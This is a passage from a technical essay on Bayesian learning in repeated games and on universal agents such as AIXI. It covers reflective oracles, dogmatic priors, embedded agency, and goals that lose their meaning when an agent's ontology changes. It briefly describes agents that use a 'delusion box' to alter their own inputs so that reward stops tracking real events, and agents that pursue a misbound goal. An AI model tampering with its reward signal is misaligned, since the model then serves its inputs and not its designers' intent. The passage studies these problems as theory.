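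Most natural limits on complexity produce neutral classes. Nachbar's examples are the strategies that remember only a fixed number of past rounds and the strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. A player can learn to predict every strategy in such a class, but can make full use of those predictions only with a strategy too complicated to belong to the class. The statistician Philip Dawid had observed in 1985 that, in Bayesian forecasting generally, the forecaster's own rule tends to be more complicated than any process the forecaster thinks possible.

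The theorem in the 1997 paper did not fully cover players who randomise and also settle for nearly optimal strategies. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, published in its final form in 2005, covered them for a large class of games, using a weaker condition on the diversity of the strategies. Nachbar calls an opposing strategy like Ben's an "evil twin" if a player could not learn to predict it without also learning that their own strategy was a bad one. If every strategy the players consider possible has an evil twin that they also consider possible, their best responses are not among the strategies they consider possible.

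Nachbar concludes that a theory in which players reach equilibrium has to build some of that equilibrium into their beliefs before play starts. He does not claim that players must fail to reach it. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to predict only the optimal strategies in the class, not all of them. With this weaker requirement, prediction and best response are compatible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices.

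### Payoffs that only one player knows

Nachbar's theorems concern the shape of the hypothesis space. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found an obstacle that remains with any hypothesis space, even if the players are not Bayesian. They replaced the money in matching pennies with prizes. If both pennies show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If Ann shows heads and Ben shows tails, she buys him a cola, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the prizes.

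Suppose both players predict well and neither randomises. Each then expects the other's actual choice with near certainty. But whatever the two choices are, one player is about to lose and would switch. At least one of them must therefore be randomising, and a rational player randomises only between options that are exactly equally good. If Ben thinks that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127, his utilities u must satisfy

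0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink cola) + 0.873 u(buy shake)

The left side is what he expects from heads, and the right side is what he expects from tails. After ten rounds there are only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so Ben could be making at most about a million different forecasts. If his tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly for any of those forecasts is zero, so in every round at least one player's prediction is bad.

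James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players with any degree of patience short of valuing all future rounds equally. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability. A small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff before play begins. Each player knows only their own payoffs and learns about the other only from the actions they see. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, which allows for occasional mistakes. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles close to an equilibrium.

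### An oracle for questions about itself

For two decades after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, the known classes with a grain of truth were small, like the prisoner's dilemma example. The obvious way to build a larger class fails. If each player is a computer program that simulates the other before responding, Ann's program simulates Ben's, which simulates Ann's, and neither ever finishes.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed replacing the simulation with a question to a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. Programs that consult the oracle can also toss coins, so each output has some probability. Each question is whether a given program T, run on input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction p. T may consult the oracle too, so a program can query the oracle about itself or about other programs that query the oracle about it.

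The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random with any bias. A program might also run for ever without any output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any figure from 0.4 to 0.6. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the oracle's answers about that program must all agree on one figure.

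A player can use such an oracle to find the probability of an opponent's next move without running the opponent's program. She asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and keeps halving the interval this way. Ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth.

The freedom to answer at random prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. Arguments of this kind, called diagonal arguments, show that no ordinary program can correctly predict every program. But if the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. At r = 1/2, this equals the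 threshold in the question, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. No other value of r works. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time.

Wyeth and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, following the original argument from 2015, to prove that one oracle can satisfy all such demands at once, for infinitely many programs that ask about one another. The proof uses infinite tables that list the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability of each output of each program. Any such table determines which tables would be correct if its figures were true. For the contrary program above, a table with r below 1/2 makes "always yes" correct, and a table with r above 1/2 makes "always no" correct. At exactly 1/2, every value from 0 to 1 is correct. Without the values in between, the correct response would jump from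 one extreme to the other, and no r would match its own response. Because the sets of correct responses have no gaps, a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions guarantees that at least one table is a correct response to itself, and such a table describes a reflective oracle.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build a large class of environments with a grain of truth. They fixed one reflective oracle and took every program that can consult it. The oracle assigns any probability left over from programs that never stop. Each program describes an environment, and Ben is part of Ann's environment. The class covers any computable strategy Ben might use, since a program need not consult the oracle.

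A Bayesian's forecasts belong to the class. The programs can be listed, so Ann can give each one a positive prior probability, for example by giving shorter programs more weight. Her forecast is then the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts, and a program with access to the oracle can produce that average.

Her best response has to be computable in the same way. Let V(heads) and V(tails) be the total future reward she expects after each choice, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

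(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2

and Ann asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and she shows heads. If the two are worth exactly the same, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is optimal. A program that merely calculated the two values to more and more decimal places could go on for ever in that case without finding a difference.

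Ann's and Ben's best responses are therefore both programs that consult the oracle. Each player's hypothesis space includes the other's program, with positive prior probability. This is unusual, because a Bayesian agent normally needs more computing power than anything it considers possible. AIXI, for example, considers every computable world and is itself uncomputable.

Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2016 paper, found that it had neither fully formulated nor proved this solution. It had not explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs, and it wrongly required every player to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues constructed the class and showed that it contains a strategy, ζ, that can represent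 complete ignorance about an opponent. For every strategy π in the class, there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects an opponent to act like ζ therefore has a grain of truth about every strategy in the class. If all players start by expecting their opponents to act like ζ and use the oracle to compute best responses, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold and play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium.

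In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, in an order the other player cannot exploit. This is surprising, because a Bayesian never has a positive reason to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which breaks the tie when both faces are equally good.

### Games that the players also have to learn

All of this assumes that the players know the rules and their own payoffs. If they do not, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. The player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, though either could win every round by changing strategy. Neither does, because each player's prior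 gives a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from the current routine. Both hypothesis spaces contain the truth, but the players never take the actions that would reveal it.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this problem. The player draws a hypothesis at random from the current posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again from the updated posterior. A hypothesis with a 5 per cent posterior probability therefore controls the player's behaviour about 5 per cent of the time, so the player sometimes tries actions that look bad on average. In the version used here, each period lasts long enough to cover most of the future reward the player cares about, and later periods cover a growing share.

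Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game where every player uses Thompson sampling over their class, the probability that each player is playing within ε of a best response approaches one. The players need not know at the start that they have opponents. Wyeth and colleagues gave fuller proofs and extended the construction to players with more than two actions. The players may not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so the equilibrium covers only the course the game takes.

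### How the class escapes the impossibility results

Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class breaks one of his conditions, that every randomising strategy has a deterministic substitute in the class. Wyeth and colleagues show this with another contrary program, which uses a numbered list of all the programs that can consult the oracle. In round t, it asks the oracle whether program t is more likely than not to choose heads at this point, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list. If a strategy is number 50, the contrary program is certain to act differently from it in round 50. So no deterministic strategy in the class can choose, in every round, an action that the contrary program might also choose. The contrary program therefore lacks the deterministic substitute needed for the argument that ruled out randomising strategies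 in matching pennies.

Foster and Young's theorem concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution. The new class is for games with computable payoffs, of which there are only countably many. A continuous distribution gives any countable set probability zero, so a result that holds for almost all payoffs can fail for every computable one. Wyeth and colleagues also explain how a tie can occur in these games. A player's forecast averages over all programs, including some that never stop, and the oracle decides how to complete those. This lets the oracle shift the forecast enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

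### Approximation without a known error, and a shared oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle to a precision chosen in advance. If one could, a contrary program could calculate the oracle's answer about the program's own behavior to within a third, which is enough to tell yes from no, and then do the opposite. A weaker kind of approximation, called limit-computability, is possible. A program can produce a series of estimates that converge on the right answer, but without any indication of how close they are.

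Leike and colleagues give a procedure that does this for one particular oracle. It lists every possible question in order. At stage k it holds provisional answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the relevant programs for k steps to check that nothing contradicts them yet. It then tries to refine these answers and add one for the next question. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It revises each answer only finitely many times, so the answers converge to those of a consistent oracle. But no one can tell whether an answer that has stood for a million stages will change at the next. The strategies built on the oracle have the same limitation.

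The players must also all use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about programs that never stop, among other things. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in the real world. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption looks much like the advance coordination that Nachbar said a successful theory would have to include, since the oracle settles beforehand which of many consistent sets of mutual beliefs the players will hold. If Ben consults a different oracle from Ann, there may be no program that can produce his strategy using her oracle. His strategy could then be missing from her hypothesis space, however many programs she considers.

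## AIXI, an agent that considers every computable world

Ann's list of oracle-consulting programs extends an older proposal, in which the hypothesis space is every computer program. Ray Solomonoff introduced this space in 1964 as part of a method of prediction, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter based an agent called AIXI on it. Theorists have defined larger spaces, some of which include uncomputable worlds, but this one covers every world that a program can simulate. It contains the fair coin, the switching wages, the seller's true demand and the winning streaks in matching pennies, which were all missing from the narrower spaces in earlier sections. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats the universal AI that Hutter's theory describes as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

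### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string of symbols x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The chance of producing a particular 10-bit program by tossing coins is 1 in 1,024, and each additional bit halves that chance. Short programs therefore get most of the weight, but every program gets some. A program can also use later coin tosses as a source of randomness (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019), so the space includes worlds governed by chance.

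For a deterministic sequence of zeros and ones, the method makes at most K wrong predictions, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Leike and Hutter state the bound this way in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the shortest program for it has 20 bits. Because of that program, the prior gives the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, however long the sequence runs. A prediction is wrong only if the bit that came up had a probability of one half or less, so each error at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. Twenty-one errors would push that probability below the minimum of 2⁻²⁰, so the predictor makes at most 20.

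Rival programs get less weight because they are longer. A program that alternates for 1,000 bits and then prints only ones fits the first 1,000 bits just as well as one that alternates forever. If specifying the number 1,000 takes ten more bits, this program has 1/1,024 of the weight of the one that alternates forever, and it reduces confidence in the next zero by only about 0.1 per cent.

Even a perfect forecaster makes errors in a world governed by chance, so the bound instead applies to the loss beyond that forecaster's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit on total prediction loss as proportional to the logarithm of one over the true world's prior weight. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, that logarithm is 13.9 nats. The agent that wrongly believed a fair coin had a 0.6 chance of heads accumulates that much extra loss in about 680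 tosses, and its losses keep growing.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI uses the same kind of prior over programs that respond to actions. At each step it sends out an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. With a final step m, the rule for the action at step k is

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ(o_k r_k) … max over a_m of Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that prints exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … o_m r_m when given the actions a₁ … a_m. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict the past from this sum. For each possible future, the rule multiplies the total reward still to come by the weight of the programs that predict that future. It then works backwards from step m, averaging over what AIXI might observe and choosing the best action at each step.

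Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.2 for going left and 0 for going right. The longer one predicts 0 for left and 1 for right. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though it assigns a probability of 0.8 to getting no reward there.

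### Uncomputable worlds and AIXI itself

Some sequences have no program that generates them, such as the sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth program ever halts. AIXI has no hypothesis that exactly describes a world that produces such a sequence.

AIXI is also missing from its own hypothesis space, which contains only computable worlds, for the same reason that no ordinary program can correctly predict every program. If a program could compute Solomonoff's predictions, another program of, say, 500 bits could print the opposite of each one. The predictor would then be wrong every time, but it can make at most 500 errors on the output of a 500-bit program. So no program can compute the predictions. AIXI makes predictions of this kind when it earns a reward for each correct guess and is designed to maximize only the next reward, so no program can compute AIXI's actions in general either.

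A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's hypothesis space. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the usual convergence theorem then doesn't apply, and two AIXIs playing a repeated game are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other. A reflective oracle solves this problem, as it did for Ann and Ben.

### The anvil problem

AIXI cannot represent itself as a machine that runs inside the world. The environment is a program that receives AIXI's actions as input. Because the formula has a "max" at every future step, AIXI plans as if it will always be there to choose the best action, and no program in the hypothesis space can change how AIXI makes that choice.

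*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI can consider a program that gives no reward after the anvil falls, or one that stops sending observations. But it cannot consider that the anvil would crush the computer it runs on, so it cannot apply what it learns about computers in general to its own choices.

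Hutter has suggested training AIXI out of such behaviour by having a person watch it and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* objects that this changes what AIXI does without changing what it believes. AIXI would remain certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, so it might not avoid a danger its trainer had not thought of.

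A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reports another reply from Hutter, that an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera. A related proposal changes how AIXI interprets an action it would not have chosen. Ordinary AIXI treats such an action as a bad choice by whoever was controlling it. The revised version works out what it would have done and compares this with what it sees its body doing. If engineers interfere harmlessly with its hardware a few times, it can learn that physical events sometimes make the two differ, and infer that an anvil might make them differ permanently. This gives it a reason to leave the anvil alone, though it still has no hypothesis in which its choices come from a computer. The method works only if the engineers run these experiments before AIXI has a chance to damage itself.

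Ring and Orseau changed the set-up. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they studied agents modelled on AIXI whose code is part of an environment that can read and rewrite it. They later proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that this later model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

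### What the designer still chooses

Even when the hypothesis space includes every program, the designer has to choose the alphabet of observations. If AIXI's only sensor is a thermometer that reads in whole degrees, its programs can describe worlds with any number of hidden processes, but they can only predict whole degrees. Its forecasts don't distinguish between worlds that always give the same readings.

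The designer also chooses the reward channel. AIXI maximises the numbers it receives through that channel, whatever the designer meant them to measure. Ring and Orseau gave their agents a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs, so the numbers can stop matching the events they are supposed to track.

The last choice is the reference machine, the universal computer that defines program length. This choice matters little for prediction. If a 300-bit translator lets machine B run machine A's programs, no program needs to be more than 300 bits longer on B, and the error bound rises by at most 300. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

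Their simplest example is an AIXI that maximizes reward over only a fixed number of steps, such as a single choice between two buttons. They choose a machine on which every program comes in two versions of equal length, one with the buttons swapped. Whatever one version predicts for the left button, the other predicts for the right, so AIXI expects the same reward from both buttons. The same construction works for any fixed number of steps and makes every possible way of behaving optimal.

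### A prior that enforces a routine

The dogmatic prior has wider consequences. It can be built around any routine that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. It uses a world called "hell" that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. Leike and Hutter mix this world with the ordinary prior in the proportions 1 to ε.

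Suppose ε is 0.01 and the value of any future lies between 0 and 1. AIXI gives hell a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, and leaves about 1 per cent for the ordinary prior. A departure from the routine is worth nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so AIXI values it at less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps to the routine as long as the routine is worth more than 0.01 under the ordinary prior.

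While AIXI follows the routine, both parts of the mixture make identical forecasts, so no observation changes the 99 per cent. The coin agent initially gave the truth a probability of one in a million and recovered after about 640 tosses. AIXI here gives the ordinary prior far more weight than that but never recovers, because it would have to depart from the routine to get the evidence. The two Bayesians in the last section who repeated their matching-pennies routines were in the same position.

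Giving the truth a positive prior probability therefore does not ensure that AIXI ever tries the better actions. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI gets one point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the routine gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the routine and averages 1/3 of a point per bit, while a random guesser would average 1/2. AIXI abandons the routine if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the distant future then doesn't affect its choice. It also does so if it comes to expect almost no reward from the routine.

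Requiring a natural reference machine would not easily rule out such a prior. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the original, and as a predictor it would make at most seven more errors. The translator in the other direction is also short if the routine is simple. Even if short translators were required in both directions, someone would still have to choose the machine to translate to and from.

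The usual remedy is to add exploration. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores more than AIXI, and on average its results approach the best possible, whichever reference machine it uses. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once it cannot get out, even very low rewards may be the best available. Adding exploration is therefore not clearly an improvement when some actions can destroy the agent.

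### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI's difficulties begin with its size. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. AIXI is like Alexei, whereas robots, animals and people are like Emmy.

They argue that a full model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy, and a full model of Emmy would be as large as she is, leaving no room for the rest of the world. Bayesian reasoning requires even more, because she should start with many complete models and discard those that the evidence contradicts, but she cannot store even one. Her size therefore keeps the truth out of her hypothesis space, whatever her designer chose to include.

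One reply is that a model can be much smaller than the thing it describes. For example, a short program can print a billion digits of π. A program can also refer to its own source code without containing an endless series of copies. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique in their examples, and they accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions.

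That moves the problem from storage to computation. To apply Bayes' rule, Emmy needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to her next observation. Physics and initial conditions determine that probability, but to find it she would have to calculate the history of the world up to the present, including her own calculations. In practice she can work out only some of the consequences, and only very roughly. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't allow for it, because the theory assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of every hypothesis.

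Emmy can still have a partial model of herself. A delivery robot can track its battery, weight and usual speed without representing its circuits, and that is enough for most deliveries. But such a model is an approximation, so the robot is like the earlier agents whose best hypothesis was false. It may do well, like the worker who learned the right tax rate from a straight line, or badly, like the seller.

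The other reply is that good prediction does not require a true hypothesis. Solomonoff's mixture predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that no program describes. Suppose a 200-bit program forecasts an uncomputable sequence with an average loss of 0.3 bits per symbol. Over 100,000 symbols, the mixture's average loss is at most 0.302. So Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI need not assume that the world is computable, only that every algorithm it might compete with is computable.

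This is a good answer to the worry about uncomputable worlds, but Demski and Garrabrant use those worlds mainly as an illustration. The guarantee covers AIXI's forecasts, while the known results about how well it acts assume that the true world is in the hypothesis space. The guarantee also requires an agent larger than every predictor it competes with. Emmy could run a mixture of the few hundred predictors that fit in her head, but the same mathematics would then guarantee only that she predicts nearly as well as the best of them.

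### Agents that predict their own actions

Several researchers have tried to put AIXI into its own hypothesis space by having it predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct version, joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the combined record of actions and observations. They tested it on a world that copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its next observation. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy.

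Learning can fail because each hypothesis now has to predict the actions too. A hypothesis that is right about the copying loses weight if it predicts the actions badly, and the action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, so no program can print them. Rescaling the forecasts so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one restores learning in deterministic worlds, whatever the actions. Solomonoff's prior does not guarantee that sum because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary who picks the worst possible actions, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions.

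Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It looks one step ahead and assumes it will then act as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns to predict the small improvements that result from this lookahead, the agent should come to plan as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some assumptions in the original proof unjustified and replaces them by giving the agent a small chance of acting randomly at each step.

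Meulemans and colleagues use a single set of hypotheses, called universes, each of which is a program that generates the agent's actions and observations. After each step the agent updates on both its action and its observation, so its action can be evidence about the world. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. If it cooperates, universes in which the copy also cooperates gain weight. An agent that treats its action as evidence will cooperate, while one that considers only what its action causes will defect.

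A program for a universe that contains the agent must be able to work out the agent's forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues therefore give every program access to an oracle that can tell it whether the agent assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being 1, given a particular history. The agent's forecast is itself an average over programs that consult the same oracle. The researchers prove that an oracle with consistent answers exists. The agent's hypothesis space then contains every computable universe, as well as universes in which it and similar agents interact with a computable environment. If the agent is in one of these universes, its forecasts of its own and others' actions converge on the truth.

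This puts the agent and its peers back into the hypothesis space. It also makes the anvil easier to represent, since a universe can be a program in which the agent's actions change after the anvil lands. The version of the agent that plans its whole future ignores its self-model and assumes, like AIXI, that it will choose every later action. The version that plans a fixed number of steps ahead uses its self-model to predict what happens after those steps, so it values dropping the anvil less if it predicts that it will then stop acting sensibly.

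Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle requires all the agents to share one prior and lets each agent query it only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future. The agents still need unlimited computing power, so Emmy could not be one of them. An agent that predicts its own actions can also still have a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues warn that self-prediction could make this problem worse, because it ties the agent's beliefs about the world to its beliefs about what it will do.

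## Goals defined in an ontology the agent later replaces

AIXI can change its whole model of the world without losing its goal, because its reward channel stays the same. But a designer might prefer to define the goal in terms of things in the world, such as rooms, people or diamonds. The goal then depends on the agent's ontology, which the agent may replace with a better one as it learns. After that change, the goal may have no clear meaning in the agent's new terms, a problem de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

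### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It has unlimited computing power, and its designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. In the agent's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6. The designers define the amount of diamond as the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

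The agent then discovers nuclear physics. Its best new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects. Nothing in any future that the new model describes meets the old definition of diamond, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. A chemist would say that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would go on counting diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it.

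An agent could also replace its ontology without discovering new physics. A practical agent would not track every atom, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about nuclei. According to Arbital, this kind of change is likely to come first.

Rebinding also raises questions the designers never had to answer. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, and forms the same bonds, but it has two extra neutrons. Whether it should count depends on why the designers wanted diamonds, which the old definition does not record. Arbital compares this to the decision people face about how much a chimpanzee matters once they learn that minds have parts.

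### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc proposed a way for an agent to translate its goal by comparing the structure of its old and new models. He worked with finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between each pair of states. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁.

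The goal gives a utility to each state of the old model, so the agent needs a map, φ, from new states to old ones. Since the two models may not match state for state, φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the agent values the new state by averaging their utilities under that distribution. De Blanc required φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match their states exactly. He also introduced a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse.

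Good maps let each model stand in for the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly, and the reverse detour should work for the old model. Translated states should also produce the right sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the two maps that minimise the total mismatch:

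Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution, and D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and found several that no small change could improve. The table shows the map from the best of ten runs and what happens to a different goal, standing on the old second square.

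| New square | Old square it translates to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 2 | Chance of returning to itself after translation both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 71.5% |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 71.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The original goal survives. Only the new right end has any value, which is what most people would expect.

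The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves left from the fifth square to the fourth. The detour through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of 0.715 and the middle square 0.283, and the shortfall adds about 0.34 nats to the total mismatch. If the agent moves left again, it reaches the middle square, but the detour gives that square a probability of only 0.27 and gives the second square 0.715, as if the agent had jumped over the middle. De Blanc describes the round trip from the new model to the old and back as close to leaving every state unchanged, but the middle square returns to itself only 27.6 per cent of the time.

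This does no harm when the goal is at the end of the corridor, where the sensors identify the square. It is harder to translate the goal of standing on old square 2, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right. If the designer chose that square for its distance from the left end, the agent should now stand on square 2, which is where the map leads it. If she chose it for its distance from the right end, the agent should stand on square 3, but the map gives that square only about half as much value. The method produces the same result in both cases because it chooses the maps by how well they predict and ignores the designer's reasons.

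De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. A system of 20 on-off switches has about a million states, so a map between two models of that size would have about a trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. De Blanc leaves open how to handle different time steps, continuous models and larger models with internal structure. He also questions his own distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about the state of the world within a model.

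Another limit is that someone must be able to list the states of both models. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and Arbital points out that there is no general rule for getting a count of diamonds from a program that predicts a webcam well. A trained network's model may not even match the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, applied a condition much like de Blanc's to three leading systems on simple control tasks and found that none faithfully modelled the dynamics of its environment.

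### Keeping the old ontology, or searching the new one

The designers could avoid translation by letting the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms. Such an agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, can count the diamonds in every future it considers. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest atomic universe that fits them is one in which an enormous computer runs such a simulation and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

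Unlike the seller with two prices, AIXI-atomic could forecast its observations very well, but it is wrong about what produces them. Arbital notes that an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens there.

Another repair is to let the ontology change and have the agent search each new model for the intended object. The search could use a description, such as a thing with six parts of one kind and six of another, bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent must express its models in a language that the search program can read, such as networks of variables linked by cause and effect. The designers also have to guess how a future model will represent carbon. Even then, the best model in that language might be a network that simulates some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside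 the simulation.

The search could instead use labelled pictures and look for whatever caused them. But the lamp and the camera also help cause a picture of a diamond, so the agent still has to work out which cause the designers meant. Arbital also describes a failure in which an agent that can model distant superintelligences concludes that one of them is probably simulating it. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

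The agent could also stay uncertain about the mapping and maximise the probability-weighted average amount of diamond across all the candidates. Suppose it gives a 99 per cent probability to the correct mapping, under which it can make 100 tonnes of diamond. It gives the other 1 per cent to a mistaken mapping under which only glass counts as diamond, and it can make a million tonnes of glass. The expected total is 99 tonnes from making diamond and 10,000 from making glass, so it makes glass. More observations would not help, because the two mappings agree about everything the agent will see.

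Arbital therefore prefers an agent that asks its programmers when the candidates disagree. But "programmer" is also a term from the old ontology. If the agent defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, it may have as much trouble finding them as finding diamonds. Inferring the goal from people's behavior doesn't avoid the problem, since the candidate goals also have to be written in some ontology.

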